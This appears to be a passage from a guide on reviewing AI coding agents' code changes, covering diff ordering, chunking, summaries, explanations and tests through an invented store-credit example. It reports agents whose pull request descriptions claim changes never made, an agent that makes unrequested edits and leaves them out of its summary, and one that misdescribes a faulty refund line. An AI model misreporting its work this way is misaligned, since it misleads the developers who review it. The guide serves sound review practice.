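A language model draws the maps in both tools and can make mistakes. In Rasoi, the same model may also have written the code, so the same misunderstanding could affect both the code and the map.

Models seem weakest at identifying the links between parts of a program. *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (2026) reports a manual check of about 60 functions. For 93.22% of them, a model found every function they called. It was more likely to miss calls when a function was very long or called more than ten others. In *CIAO* (2026), developers who read AI-written architecture documents generally found them accurate, but some reported missing parts, and arrows in the diagrams that should not have been there.

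Another problem with comparing two maps is that a model may describe unchanged code differently the second time. *Recovering Software Architecture Intent from Historical Work Items using Generative AI* (2026) found that a model named the same parts fairly consistently across repeated runs but was less consistent about the links between them. The model drew its diagrams from descriptions of planned work rather than from code, so the problem may be smaller in Rasoi. Vibe-GUIDE gives its model the previous graph and asks it to keep unchanged modules as they were. Even so, a new arrow on a map doesn't prove that the agent added a connection, so a developer would need to check the code to confirm it.

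Maps are also designed to omit details. Rasoi shows only the main modules and explicit relations, and Vibe-GUIDE uses about eight cards whether a project is large or small. Changes outside functions, such as library upgrades, are easy to lose. Gyawali and colleagues' tool, CG-Diff, arranges a diff by function calls and attaches such changes to a related function, but one participant still felt that some were missing. The file list therefore remains useful even when a diagram is available.

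### Checking the store-credit change

In the invented example, the developer compares the 12 changed files with the list of expected parts. Eight files cover the balance, the checkout and the refunds, with tests for each, so the agent hasn't skipped a requested part entirely. The other four contain the date clean-up and the library upgrade, which weren't part of the request. The developer can spot these from the file list alone, and a diagram could also show that the invoices and the order history depend on the date code.

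To find out whether the feature needs the library upgrade, the developer could undo the changes to those two files and rerun the tests. A failure would suggest that something depends on the new version, but a pass would be weaker evidence that nothing does. Goel and colleagues automatically removed blocks of code whenever the available tests still passed without them. More than half of the removed blocks were needed, mostly because no test exercised what they did.

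The refunds look fine on this check, because the developer expected them to change and they did. A correct version of the refund code might contain these two lines:

```
refund_to_card(order.total - order.credit_used)
restore_credit(order.credit_used)
```

The agent wrote these instead:

```
refund_to_card(order.total)
restore_credit(order.credit_used)
```

Both versions call the same two functions, so a diagram would show the same nodes and links for either. The diagram would also look the same if a condition were wrong, for example if the code restored credit only on orders above 50 euros instead of on all orders. To find the fault, someone has to read the refund code or try returning an order paid for partly with credit.

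## Reading a large diff: grouping, order and risk

The refund fault is somewhere in 620 changed lines. A diff records every change accurately, but it gives the developer little help in working out where to start reading, which edits belong together, or which ones could do damage.

### What a diff leaves out

A diff can't show an edit that the agent should have made and didn't. In the invented example, suppose the agent kept the shop's old card-refund line and added a line below it to restore the credit. The diff would contain this:

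```
  refund_to_card(order.total)
+ restore_credit(order.credit_used)
```

The new line, marked with a plus, is correct. The mistake is in the line above it, which has no colour because the agent didn't change it. A developer who skims only the red and green lines will miss the mistake.

Diffs can also make a change look bigger than it is. When an agent moves 50 lines to another file, a simple diff shows 50 deletions in one file and 50 additions in the other. The reader has to compare them to find out whether anything else changed.

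The order of the files causes trouble too. Most review tools sort them alphabetically by path, meaning the folder name followed by the file name. With invented names, the store-credit change might appear like this:

| Position | File | Part of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `checkout/amount_due` | Checkout |
| 2 | `checkout/payment_page` | Checkout |
| 3 | `config/library_settings` | Library upgrade |
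| 4 | `credit/balance` | Balance |
| 5 | `credit/balance_storage` | Balance |
| 6 | `dates/display` | Date clean-up |
| 7 | `dates/parse` | Date clean-up |
| 8 | `packages` | Library upgrade |
| 9 | `refunds/refund_order` | Refunds |
| 10 | `tests/balance` | Balance test |
| 11 | `tests/checkout` | Checkout test |
| 12 | `tests/refunds` | Refund test |

The reader sees the checkout code before the balance it uses, and the two halves of the upgrade are four files apart. The refund code comes after 360 lines of other code, and another 120 lines separate it from its test.

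### How much the order matters

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Breaking the Alphabet*, surveyed 1,355 developers, most recruited from 182 open-source projects. Of those who rated alphabetical file order, 10.2% called it optimal, 53.9% called it suboptimal and the rest were neutral. More than half (57.6%) said they read files in some other order, often starting with the most important ones. They complained that alphabetical order separates code from its tests and puts the main file halfway down the list. Some had written comments that a later file made irrelevant. Those who defended alphabetical order said that its predictability makes a file easy to find again, or that order hardly matters in a small change.

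The survey also found that 63.9% of respondents thought file order had or might have affected their ability to find bugs. Only about 8% said it definitely had, so the result reflects widespread uncertainty more than bugs they remembered missing.

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) provide firmer evidence in *First Come First Served*, an experiment in which 106 people reviewed a change with two unrelated bugs, one in the first file and one in the last. Which bug came first was random. One bug denied a discount to customers at a certain membership level. Of the 56 people who saw its file first, 34 found it (61%), compared with 18 of the 50 who saw it last (36%). Rahman and colleagues describe this as a 64% lower likelihood, but 64% is the fall in the odds, and the share who found the bug fell by 25 percentage points. For the other bug, in a shipping calculation, the gap was smaller and could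 easily be due to chance. About three-quarters of the participants thought position had made no difference to them, so reviewers may not notice the effect in their own work.

The pattern is much weaker in project histories. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests and checked whether the next change to each file was a bug fix. This was true of 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of files in thirtieth. The paper identified bug fixes by words such as "fix" and "error" in developers' notes, a rough measure that marks more than half of all the files as faulty. Position also isn't random, because files are listed alphabetically and a folder called `tests` always comes late. The number of files in a pull request had a clearer link with attention, as each extra file was associated with about 8.7% lower odds that any given file received a comment.

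*Not One to Rule Them All* (Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues, 2025) found that reviewers' comments departed from alphabetical order in 44.6% of pull requests. According to Gyawali and colleagues, the same study found that comments followed alphabetical order more closely as the number of commented files grew, so reviewers may depart from it least when they most need to.

A simple alternative is to put the files with the largest changes first. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and Kalina, 2023) tested this on IntelliJ IDEA, a large commercial code editor. Ordering by size was better than alphabetical order at placing the files that needed the most review effort near the top. In the store-credit change, it would probably also put the 80-line refund file near the top. Size is a poor guide for the library upgrade, though, because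 one changed version number can affect the whole shop.

### A review process designed by developers

Heander and colleagues, from Lund University and the toolmaker JetBrains, asked developers to design a process for reviewing agents' multi-file changes that would help reviewers tell which edits are important. The study consisted of four workshops and a survey.

In the first workshop, 17 practitioners wrote down 64 challenges, sorted them into groups and voted on how serious each group was. Trust received 12 of the 17 "dangerous" votes and lack of control received the other five. The groups for code quality and user interface received only milder votes. The researchers used these results to choose which problems to work on. Seven of the practitioners returned for the next workshop, where they sketched tools on drawings of a code editor. The researchers then turned the sketches into a prototype.

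The design has three levels. A reviewer starts with an overview of the whole change, moves to an analysis of each file, and finally reads snippets of code. Seven ideas, which the researchers call constructs, support the process:

| Construct | Where it appears | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Walk-through | Overview | An AI-written tour of the change and the reasons for it |
| Risk-per-file | File analysis | A signal that changing this file could have serious effects |
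| Risk-per-line | File analysis | The same signal for single lines |
| Judge | File analysis | Another AI's verdict, shown as red, yellow and green lights |
| Security cage | File analysis | Limits on what the agent may do, shown to the reviewer |
| Chunk | Snippet review | A small set of edits that belong together |
| Zooming in and out | All levels | Movement between the whole change and its details |

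The overview also includes diagrams of the program's structure and data flow. One sketch showed how many tokens the agent had spent on each part of the change, to hint at parts it may have neglected or overcomplicated. At the snippet level, each chunk of code links to the part of the request it serves and to the agent's recorded reasoning.

Risk is the hardest of these ideas to quantify. The researchers define it by consequences, so a line that controls security or important logic carries more risk than one with a minor role. In their sketch, the participants instead treated rarely changed files and lines as risky. That could work for refund code that nobody has touched in two years, but it would give the same warning for a date file untouched for just as long. It also wouldn't work for a new file, such as one the agent created to store balances, because the file would have no change history.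 Heander and colleagues mention a commercial tool, CodeAnt, that uses a file's past volatility as a risk signal, which suggests that frequent change can also be a warning.

The researchers surveyed other developers about the design and received 97 replies. They discarded 54 as AI-generated, judging by signs such as completion times, similar answers and leaked prompts. The remaining 43 respondents watched an animation of the prototype but did not use it. On a five-point scale, they rated snippet review 3.91 on average, file analysis 3.69 and the overview 3.50. Compared with their current tools, 63% expected the prototype to reduce the overall effort of a review, and 52% expected it to reduce the effort of judging whether code was trustworthy.

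These figures show that the design appealed to people, but not that it saves effort or catches faults. Thirty-five percent of the respondents had also taken part in an earlier workshop, so some were rating ideas they had helped to develop. Respondents doubted the security cage most, and several said that limits on an agent belong in its settings. They were more positive about chunks, which several found useful for understanding a change even when the chunks could not be applied separately.

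### Trust calibration or comprehension

Heander and colleagues conclude that reviewing an agent's multi-file change is "a trust-calibration problem rather than a diffing problem". They argue that AI-written code looks equally confident throughout, so reviewers read every line with equal care, which tires them. They attribute most of the mental strain to this lack of warning signs rather than to difficulty in understanding the code. If they are right, a tool that only makes diffs easier to follow would not solve the main problem.

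The votes on danger support part of this. However, when the researchers sorted the 64 challenges by topic, the most frequent were broken code (13) and code that did not match the developer's intent (8). Lack of trust came up five times. The researchers set the two most frequent topics aside because they thought these were better handled while the agent writes the code. That is reasonable when choosing what tool to design, but it weakens the study as evidence about what makes review hard, since catching broken or unwanted code is a large part of a reviewer's job. The researchers also acknowledge that they introduced the label "trust-calibration" themselves at the start of the third workshop, though no participant objected to it.

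The study did not make a comparison with code written by people, but Rahman and colleagues' survey suggests that much of the difficulty is the same for such code. Respondents gave 2,093 answers about what makes multi-file reviews hard. Of these, 836 concerned understanding the effects of a change across files, 439 keeping track of links between files, and 436 deciding where to focus. Reviewers therefore had trouble with both comprehension and attention before agents wrote much of their code.

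The two are also hard to separate in practice. A warning on the refund file might lead the developer to spend ten minutes there, but they would still have to work out that the card should receive only what the customer paid by card. And they can't judge how risky the date clean-up is without knowing that invoices use it.

Another problem, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the proposed judge's verdicts come from a language model and so are as opaque as the code they assess. They still think the judge can direct reviewers' attention, provided the display makes clear that its verdicts are only probable. This matters most for green lights, because a false green may hide a fault, which is worse than the time a reviewer loses to a false red.

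The study makes a good case that reviewers of agents' code need help dividing their effort. It doesn't show that this is a bigger problem than understanding the code, and the idea its respondents seemed to like most, the chunk, largely helps with understanding.

### Splitting a change into chunks

A chunk is the smallest set of edits, possibly across several files, that can be applied together without breaking the build or the tests. Heander and colleagues describe what a chunk should look like but give no procedure for finding one. Other researchers have worked on the problem for years under the name "untangling". Muto, Ueno and Hayashi (2026), in *D-Diff*, list methods based on fixed rules, on graphs of related edits and on language models. A tool that uses a graph could work roughly as follows:

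1. Divide the diff into small edits, such as runs of neighbouring changed lines.
2. Link two edits when one needs the other, for example because one creates a function and the other calls it.
3. Treat each set of linked edits as a possible chunk.
4. Apply each possible chunk alone to the original program, then build it and run the tests.
5. If that fails, add the edits it was missing and try again.

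In the invented change, the checkout code records `credit_used` on each order and the refund code reads it, so the tool links them. Both also call the balance code. The three test files share a setup step that pays for an order with credit and then returns the order, so none of the tests can pass until all five feature files are in place. The feature and its tests therefore form one chunk of 8 files and 490 lines.

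The two date files work without the rest of the diff and form a chunk of 90 lines. The two upgrade files form a separate chunk of 40 lines, as long as the feature also passes its tests with the old library. If the feature fails those tests, the developer can't apply it without the upgrade and has to review both changes together.

A chunk can pass the tests and still be a poor unit to review. For example, a new function that nothing calls yet will pass on its own, but it makes little sense without the code that will use it. Two unrelated jobs can end up in one chunk because they share a helper function. The right boundary also depends on the team. Muto and colleagues note that organisations disagree about what counts as a single task, so a person usually has to correct an automatic split.

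Their tool, D-Diff, makes this correction easier. Most tools show the diff of only one commit, a set of changes saved in a project's history, at a time. D-Diff covers two consecutive commits by showing three versions of a file side by side: before the first commit, between the two commits, and after the second. The developer can click a button to move a line or a block of lines into the other commit, or edit the middle version directly.

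Eight computer science students tried D-Diff on real pairs of commits in which the researchers had moved a random 20% of the changed lines to the wrong commit. Each student did four tasks with D-Diff and four with VS Code plus an extension for managing commits. The median time was 530 seconds with VS Code and 230 with D-Diff, and every student was faster with D-Diff. In VS Code, the students switched screens an average of 18.6 times per task.

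Accuracy did not differ significantly. Students had the most trouble when a single line mixed changes from both commits, often because they did not notice. The time saving may be smaller in ordinary work, because the researchers created the errors by moving whole lines, which D-Diff's buttons are good at undoing. The tool handles only one file and two commits, so it could not yet rearrange the 12-file store-credit change.

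### Using calls to set a reading order

Even a well-chosen chunk can be long, and the reader of a 490-line feature still needs a place to start. CG-Diff, the tool from Gyawali and colleagues, sets an order by following calls between functions:

1. List the functions that the change adds or edits.
2. Link each one to the other functions on the list that it calls.
3. Find the entry points, which are the functions that nothing else on the list calls.
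4. Follow the calls from each entry point, placing each function after the one that calls it.

Each entry point produces a group, and the reader can go through it from top to bottom regardless of which files the functions are in. CG-Diff puts the groups with the most changed lines first. For the store-credit feature, the groups might look like this:

```
pay_order
    calculate_payment
    spend_credit
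        save_balance

return_order
    restore_credit
        save_balance
```

The first group shows what happens when a customer pays, and the second shows what happens when they return an order. Both groups include `save_balance` because paying and returning both lead to it. `return_order` calls `refund_to_card`, but that function is missing because the agent did not change it. The developer may have to look it up elsewhere to check what it does with the amount it receives.

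In the study mentioned earlier, seven developers (three professional engineers and four academic researchers) each reviewed one pull request in CG-Diff and another on GitHub, with 25 minutes for each. In CG-Diff, they got an overview from the tree of calls before reading much code, and could click through to a function. One used the tree as a table of contents. On GitHub, they had to guess what mattered from the names of files and functions, and one read a whole function before realising it was not the one they needed. But in CG-Diff, one participant saw the same function in several groups and wrongly thought the author had written it several times.

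After each review, the participants summarised the change, proposed how to split it into three commits, and described how they would read it a second time. The results were comparable for the two tools. So the study suggests that CG-Diff makes a change easier to navigate, but not that it helps people understand the change better. The researchers did not measure how many bugs the participants found. They expect the tool to help less when a reviewer already knows the code, as the developer in the web shop would.

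Reading in call order works for changes where one action leads to another, such as the store-credit feature. It helps little with a settings file or with date functions that don't call one another.

### Showing the reviewer less

Hiding part of the material is another way to direct attention. Meta tested this with an AI tool that proposes small code fixes in response to reviewers' comments. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani et al., 2025) reports two randomised trials from late 2024 that compared reviews with and without these fixes.

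In the first trial, both the code's author and the reviewers saw the patches. Changes stayed in review 5.5% longer, and reviewers spent 6.7% more time looking at them. According to feedback from engineers, this was because reviewers felt responsible for checking the AI's patch as well as the author's code. For the second trial, the team collapsed the patches for reviewers, who could still open them, but left them visible to authors. The remaining differences in review time were small and not statistically significant. Authors applied patches in response to 10.5% of the comments that called for a code change, about the same as the 10.7% in the first trial.

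Reviewers can therefore end up doing work on anything they see on the screen, even when it is optional. But Meta could safely hide the patches from reviewers because authors still had to check them. When an agent writes the whole change, the reviewer may be the only person who looks at it, so a collapsed file may go unread. The trials also measured time rather than missed faults, and the patches were much smaller than a 12-file change.

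### What current tools offer

GitHub, the most widely used review site in Rahman and colleagues' survey, has kept its file list but added other ways to organise a change. The list puts folders before files at the same level, according to GitHub's *Pull request “Files changed” public preview experience* (2025). In the invented shop, this would move `packages` to the end, even further from the settings that belong with it. GitHub's *Grouping changes in a pull request with Copilot in public preview* (2025) announced an AI feature that sorts edits into groups such as configuration updates and test improvements. Groups like these would bring the upgrade's two files together, but a group for tests would again separate the refund test from the refund code.

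GitHub also supports stacked pull requests, a chain of smaller pull requests in which each builds on the one below and shows only its own part of the diff. GitHub's *About stacked PRs* advises putting foundations such as the database structure at the bottom and the code that depends on them higher up. GitHub's *Stacked pull requests are now in public preview* (2026) adds that coding agents can work with stacks, and that a map at the top of the page shows where each pull request fits. Someone still has to divide the work into layers, whereas the other tools here sort a finished diff.

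Several smaller products group or reorder files automatically:

- cubic's *Intelligent diff ordering* gives the example of adding coupon codes to a checkout. The tool puts the coupon lookup and the price calculation first, then the code that connects them to the website, and finally the checkout page.
- CodeRabbit, an AI review service, sorts related blocks of code into "cohorts" and presents them layer by layer.
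- Devin's review tool has a Guide view, which groups related edits from different files and explains them, and a File tree view, which leaves them ungrouped. It also recognises moved code and shows it as a move.
- Amp's *Intelligently Ordered Diffs* describes a button that switches between alphabetical order and an order chosen by AI, with the files that best explain the change at the top.

These descriptions come from the vendors and do not show that people find more faults when they use the tools. The reading order also differs between tools, since cubic starts with the underlying code and works up to the page that uses it, while CG-Diff starts with the calling function and works down.

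Some default settings deserve caution when an agent has written the tests. Amp shows test files in muted colours below the important ones, and Devin's review tool leaves tests out of its line counts unless the user changes the setting. Devin's tool would count the store-credit change as 440 lines instead of 620, leaving out the 180 lines of tests that the agent wrote.

### An order for the store-credit change

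The developer in the invented example can group the files by hand, whatever tool they use. A sensible reading order would be:

| Step | What to read | Files | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Library upgrade and its settings | 2 | 40 |
| 2 | Feature: checkout and its test | 3 | 200 |
| 3 | Feature: refunds and their test | 2 | 140 |
| 4 | Feature: balance and its test | 3 | 150 |
| 5 | Date clean-up | 2 | 90 |
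| Total | | 12 | 620 |

The library upgrade comes first because it is short, nobody asked for it, and it could affect every other part of the shop. The developer also needs to know which library version the feature will run on before judging the feature.

The feature is a single chunk, but the developer can read it in parts, each with its own test. Starting with the balance would follow cubic's approach and suit someone who had never seen the code. This developer knows what a balance is for, so they can start with the checkout and go straight to the refunds, which have to reverse what the checkout did. Gyawali and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers wanted related changes close together so they could compare them and catch inconsistencies. In this order, the developer also reaches the refund code after 240 lines instead of 360.

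The date clean-up comes last because the feature doesn't depend on it. It still needs a careful reading if the developer wants to keep it, because the invoices and the order history use the same code.

At step 2, the developer reads that the code charges the card `order.total - credit_used`. At step 3, they read that it refunds `order.total` to the card. Because they read the two calculations one soon after the other, they have a good chance of noticing the mismatch, provided they also read the unchanged lines in the diff.

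## Using the tool's summaries and explanations

Most agents finish a job by summarizing what they did. In the invented example, the summary is six words ("adds store credit; all tests pass") and the diff is 620 lines. A developer who missed the refund fault in the diff could also ask the agent to explain the refund code. Summaries and explanations can save a lot of reading, but only if the developer knows how much to trust them.

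### Four kinds of text about a change

| Kind of text | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Short summary | What the agent reports having done | Whether it did so, and what else it did |
| Structured summary linked to code | Where to find the code behind each statement | Whether that code works, and what the unmentioned code does |
| Guided walk-through | How the agent meant the parts to fit together | Whether they do fit, and what the tour skipped |
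| Answer in chat | Where to look to settle one question | Anything the developer didn't think to ask |

A short summary is usually the agent's closing message or the description of its pull request. A structured summary describes the change in separate statements, each linked to specific lines. A walk-through also gives an order for reading the change, as in the AI-written tour at the start of Heander and colleagues' review design.

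In chat, the developer chooses what the tool explains. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes an agent that answers reviewers' questions with evidence tied to specific places in the code. The paper notes that reviewers can often settle questions about maintainability from the nearby lines, but need to understand the whole change to answer questions about faults in behaviour. The refund fault is an example of the second kind, because a reviewer can see that the refund line is wrong only by comparing it with what the checkout charges.

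None of these texts is independent evidence that the code is correct, because the same misunderstanding can affect both the code and the model's account of it, as with Rasoi's maps. Even an accurate description shows only what the code does, not whether the shop needs it to do that.

A tool's summary or explanation is more useful when it cites something the model didn't write, such as the recorded output of a test run. According to *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026), an agent's pull request usually contains the diff and a description but often omits the history of how the agent worked. Reviewers need evidence of what the agent verified and a description that matches the code. The paper describes a way to extract such information from the agent's trajectory, the record of its steps, and to cite the step each item came from. The statement "All tests pass" would then cite the test run,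 so the developer could see which tests ran and when.

### What makes a summary usable

In Tang and colleagues' study of PASTA, developers could request changes by editing summaries. Some summaries were too general to show where an edit belonged, and long ones slowed people down. Participants wanted to start with a short version and expand it, to hover over a sentence and see the matching code, and to have the wording stay the same wherever the code had not changed.

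*NaturalEdit* (Tang, Meininger and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool with all three features. The developer can choose an overview, a step-by-step account or a line-by-line explanation, each as paragraphs or bullet points. Hovering over part of the summary highlights the code it describes. The tool links the summary to the code's structure instead of to line numbers, so the links usually still work after later edits. When the code changes, the tool updates the existing summary and marks only the words that differ.

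Stable wording matters more than it might seem. For the invented refund change, a summary that kept its old wording might show this:

```
  When a customer returns an order, the shop refunds
- the order total to the card.
+ the order total to the card and restores any credit used.
```

A developer who knows that the order total includes the part paid with credit could spot the fault in that sentence. If the model had instead written a fresh summary, such as "handles returns for orders paid with credit", the developer could not have spotted the fault from the summary.

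However, more detailed summaries can make important changes harder to spot. Two computer scientists rated 72 of NaturalEdit's summaries and 487 of its links to code. Most average scores were 4.5 or higher out of 5, but the most detailed summaries in paragraph form scored only 3.75 for how clearly important changes stood out. They contained so much rewording that significant edits were hard to tell from trivial ones.

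In a user study, 20 developers worked with NaturalEdit and with a plainer version that offered one fixed paragraph, no links and only manual editing of the summary. They completed 95.0% of tasks correctly with NaturalEdit and 81.7% with the plainer version, in about the same time. Each developer did three small tasks with each version, so these rates would mean 57 and 49 successes out of 60. The developers inspected the links more often than they did anything else, and did so first after 44 of 68 generated changes.

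The result is encouraging, but the study changed several features at once. NaturalEdit also helps developers turn a vague request into a precise one before the model writes any code, so the better results may come from clearer requests rather than better checking afterwards.

### Descriptions that do not match the code

Gong and colleagues, whose finding about omitted changes came up earlier, also measured how often agents' pull request descriptions fail to match the code. They gave each of 23,247 pull requests from five agents a score between 0 and 1:

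```
score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type
```

The scope part compares the length of the description with the amount of changed code. The file part checks, for example, whether test files changed when the description mentions tests. The task part compares the wording with the type of job, such as a bug fix or a new feature. The researchers treated any score below 0.61 as a serious mismatch.

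By this measure, 406 descriptions (1.7%) were seriously mismatched. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The researchers sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. The most common problem, in 45.4% of them, was that the description claimed a change the agent had not made. Another 18.8% contained placeholder or boilerplate text.

The 1.7% is a rough estimate of the most obvious cases. Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand. Judged against their labels, the score missed 45% of the clear mismatches, and 26% of the pull requests it flagged were false alarms. The score is also poor at detecting the problem in the store-credit example. The agent's summary mentions a feature and tests, and the change contains both, so the summary could get full marks for file types and task type. Even with zero for scope, it would score 0.7 and pass,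 despite omitting the library upgrade.

Projects accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with serious mismatches and 80.0% of the others. Among merged pull requests, those with serious mismatches took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 hours for the others. Both differences remained after the researchers accounted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change.

Reviewers may have rejected these changes for reasons other than their descriptions. Copilot produced 234 of the 406 mismatches, and projects accepted only 3.4% of those 234, some of which may have been unfinished. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", and nobody would merge an empty diff, however well the agent described it. For Cursor, the acceptance rates were much closer, at 67.7% with a serious mismatch and 73.3% without. The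 delay was also measured mostly on pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, which wrote 77 of the 115 mismatched ones that projects merged.

Acceptance of a pull request is weak evidence that someone compared its description with the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests from the collection that Gong and colleagues used, and found that 61% had no review and only about 16% had a review involving a person. A maintainer can read a change and merge it without leaving a review, so these figures overstate how many changes went unread, but probably not by enough to make acceptance a good measure of careful reading.

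*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) provides similar evidence from 111 changes that Copilot proposed to make software faster, which projects accepted or rejected without written comments. The accepted and rejected changes had descriptions of similar length with similar claims. The accepted ones tended to be in projects that had already merged more work by agents, so a project's habits may matter more than the agent's description.

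### Explanations and trust

*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) tested how explanations affect reviewers. Its 34 participants, recruited online, included professional developers and students. Each reviewed nine Python changes of fewer than 55 lines, and GPT-4o recommended accepting or rejecting each change. There were three levels of explanation, and each participant reviewed three changes at each level.

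| What participants saw | Average trust (out of 5) | Agreement with the AI | Average time per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 66.7% | 164 seconds |
| Recommendation and written feedback | 3.77 | 89.2% | 148 seconds |
| The same, plus explanations on highlighted code | 3.99 | 77.5% | 166 seconds |

In the last condition, participants could hover over a highlighted piece of code to see how it had led to the feedback. Trust was highest in this condition, but the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with the recommendation alone. Agreement differed significantly only between the recommendation alone and the version with written feedback. Time did not differ significantly.

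The study recorded decisions as well as trust, but it can't show whether explanations help people decide correctly, because the AI's recommendation always matched what the project had done with the change. Someone who followed every recommendation without reading any code would have made all nine decisions correctly. A useful explanation should raise trust in good advice and lower it in bad advice, but these participants never received bad advice. The trust questionnaire also included the item "I can count on it to be correct all the time", which a reviewer shouldn't believe.

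The highlighted explanations may have made people think harder. Every comment expressing disagreement with the AI's reasoning, or uncertainty about it, came from participants who were shown these explanations. One participant overruled the AI's recommendation after noticing that the reasoning seemed to contradict it. This was sensible, although the resulting decision differed from the project's own.

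The differences between conditions may also be partly due to the tasks, because an error in the software that shuffled them paired some changes with some conditions too often. Also, the AI explained its review of short changes written by other people, whereas a coding agent explains its own work across many files.

### Do explanations reduce over-trust?

Researchers outside software have studied this question for longer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and this route went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

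On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route did not clearly change how often people accepted wrong suggestions. On large mazes, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong suggestions. A route written out in words ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation, because following it took so much work. In a group of only 15 people who saw the part of the route beyond the wall in blue, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Higher pay for correct answers also made people more careful. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, so an explanation reduces over-trust when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

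Fok and Weld (2023) are more pessimistic in *In Search of Verifiability*. They compiled 29 results from earlier studies to see whether a person and an AI together did better than either alone. The explanation let the person verify the AI's answer in only five cases, which were also the only cases in which it clearly helped. Most of the other explanations showed which information had influenced the AI, for example by highlighting words in a film review. Such an explanation can look reasonable even when the answer is wrong.

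One of the five successes is the maze study, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both hold that an explanation helps when it makes an answer easier to check, and they differ mainly on how often that happens. Fok and Weld's case depends partly on their own judgement of which explanations allowed verification, and they made that judgement after the results were known.

Statements about code vary in how easily a developer can check them. Checking "The refund amount is set on this line" takes seconds, but checking "No other part of the shop is affected" could mean searching the whole program. Fok and Weld point out that some checks can confirm a claim but not disprove it. For example, if a proposed route out of a maze goes through a wall, that doesn't prove the maze has no exit. Similarly, if an agent says that a line limits the refund and it doesn't, some other line still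 might.

Recent experiments with code give more support to the pessimists. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are lines of code stating something that must be true of a program's result. For the invented shop, an assertion might state that a card refund never exceeds the card payment. Each participant saw ten AI-written assertions, most with a comment explaining them in plain language.

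The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what guessing would achieve, and they were equally confident about both. The comments gave no overall benefit. Poor comments led to less accurate judgements than good ones, but people who saw poor comments were more confident (4.25 out of 5) than people who saw no comment (3.99). The researchers deliberately included three kinds of flawed comment and only one accurate kind, so the lack of an overall benefit may not apply to a tool whose comments are usually right, though the extra confidence that poor comments produced is still a concern.

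Readers can miss flaws in code even when the explanation of it is accurate, especially if they can't read the code themselves. In Virk and Liu's *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), ten marketing and sales professionals read explanations of AI-written data analyses. The researchers had corrected the explanations to match the code, warned participants that the AI often made mistakes, and offered a bonus to those who found the most. Participants still missed many serious flaws, and they were worst at noticing what the AI had left out.

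In a second survey, Virk and Liu split the explanations into clearly separated steps. Eight of nine people then noticed one fairly obvious flaw, that the AI had tested a single price instead of a range, compared with five of ten in the first survey. The steps did little to help people notice most other flaws. A vibe coder who reads only the agent's explanation of the store-credit change would be in a similar position, since the missing library upgrade is the kind of omission these participants overlooked.

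Explanations can also affect what people do with code regardless of its quality. In an experiment with 173 programmers, Li, Treude and Turel (*Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, 2025) found that AI-written comments influenced how much of an AI's code people adopted, whatever their expertise. Adoption, like agreement in Gao and colleagues' study, doesn't measure whether people judged the code well.

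### Asking about the refund

In the invented example, the developer starts by comparing the summary with the list of changed files. The summary covers the feature and its tests but not the four changed files outside the request.

The developer can then ask the agent to list all 12 files, with the reason for each change. The developer would easily notice if a file were missing from the list. The reasons deserve less weight, because Goel and colleagues found that models are poor at spotting their own unneeded code.

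For the refunds, a developer could ask the tool, "Which line sets the amount refunded to the card when a customer paid partly with credit?" This is better than "Do refunds work with store credit?", which the tool can answer with just a yes, giving the developer nothing to check.

Suppose the agent replies that the call to `refund_to_card` in `refunds/refund_order` refunds only the amount the customer paid by card. The developer opens the file instead of relying on code quoted in the reply, and finds `refund_to_card(order.total)`. The agent named the right line but described it wrongly. The checkout subtracts the credit from `order.total` to get the card payment, so the total must include the credit, and the call refunds too much to the card.

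The agent might then reply that `refund_to_card` never refunds more than the customer paid by card. That would make the refund safe, so the developer has to open that function too, even though it isn't in the diff. In this example the function has no such limit, so the refund is still wrong.

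## Running tests and trying the program

A developer can also find the refund fault without reading any code, by returning an order. Suppose a customer in the invented shop buys a jacket for 100 euros, pays 30 with store credit and 70 by card, and later sends it back. The shop should refund 70 to the card and 30 in credit. The agent correctly reports in its summary that all tests pass, but its code sends 100 to the card and also restores the 30 in credit, so the customer gets 130.

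### What a passing test shows

Passing tests cover only the situations tested, and they don't show that the expected results were right. A test can also run a line without checking what it did. In the store-credit change, the shared setup step in the agent's tests processes a return for an order paid partly with credit. This runs the faulty refund line, but no test checks how much money was refunded. The line would still count toward "coverage", the share of lines that tests run.

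The value of a pass therefore depends on what the test compares, and on where its expected result came from. Here are four tests of a 100-euro refund:

| Test (invented example) | How the customer paid | Expected card refund | Actual card refund | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's old test | 100 by card | 100 | 100 | Pass |
| The agent's test | 100 by card, leaving some credit unused | 100 | 100 | Pass |
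| A test copied from the agent's code | 70 by card, 30 in credit | 100 | 100 | Pass |
| A test based on the shop's refund rule | 70 by card, 30 in credit | 70 | 100 | Fail |

The first two exist in the example. The agent could easily have written the third, and the developer has to supply the fourth.

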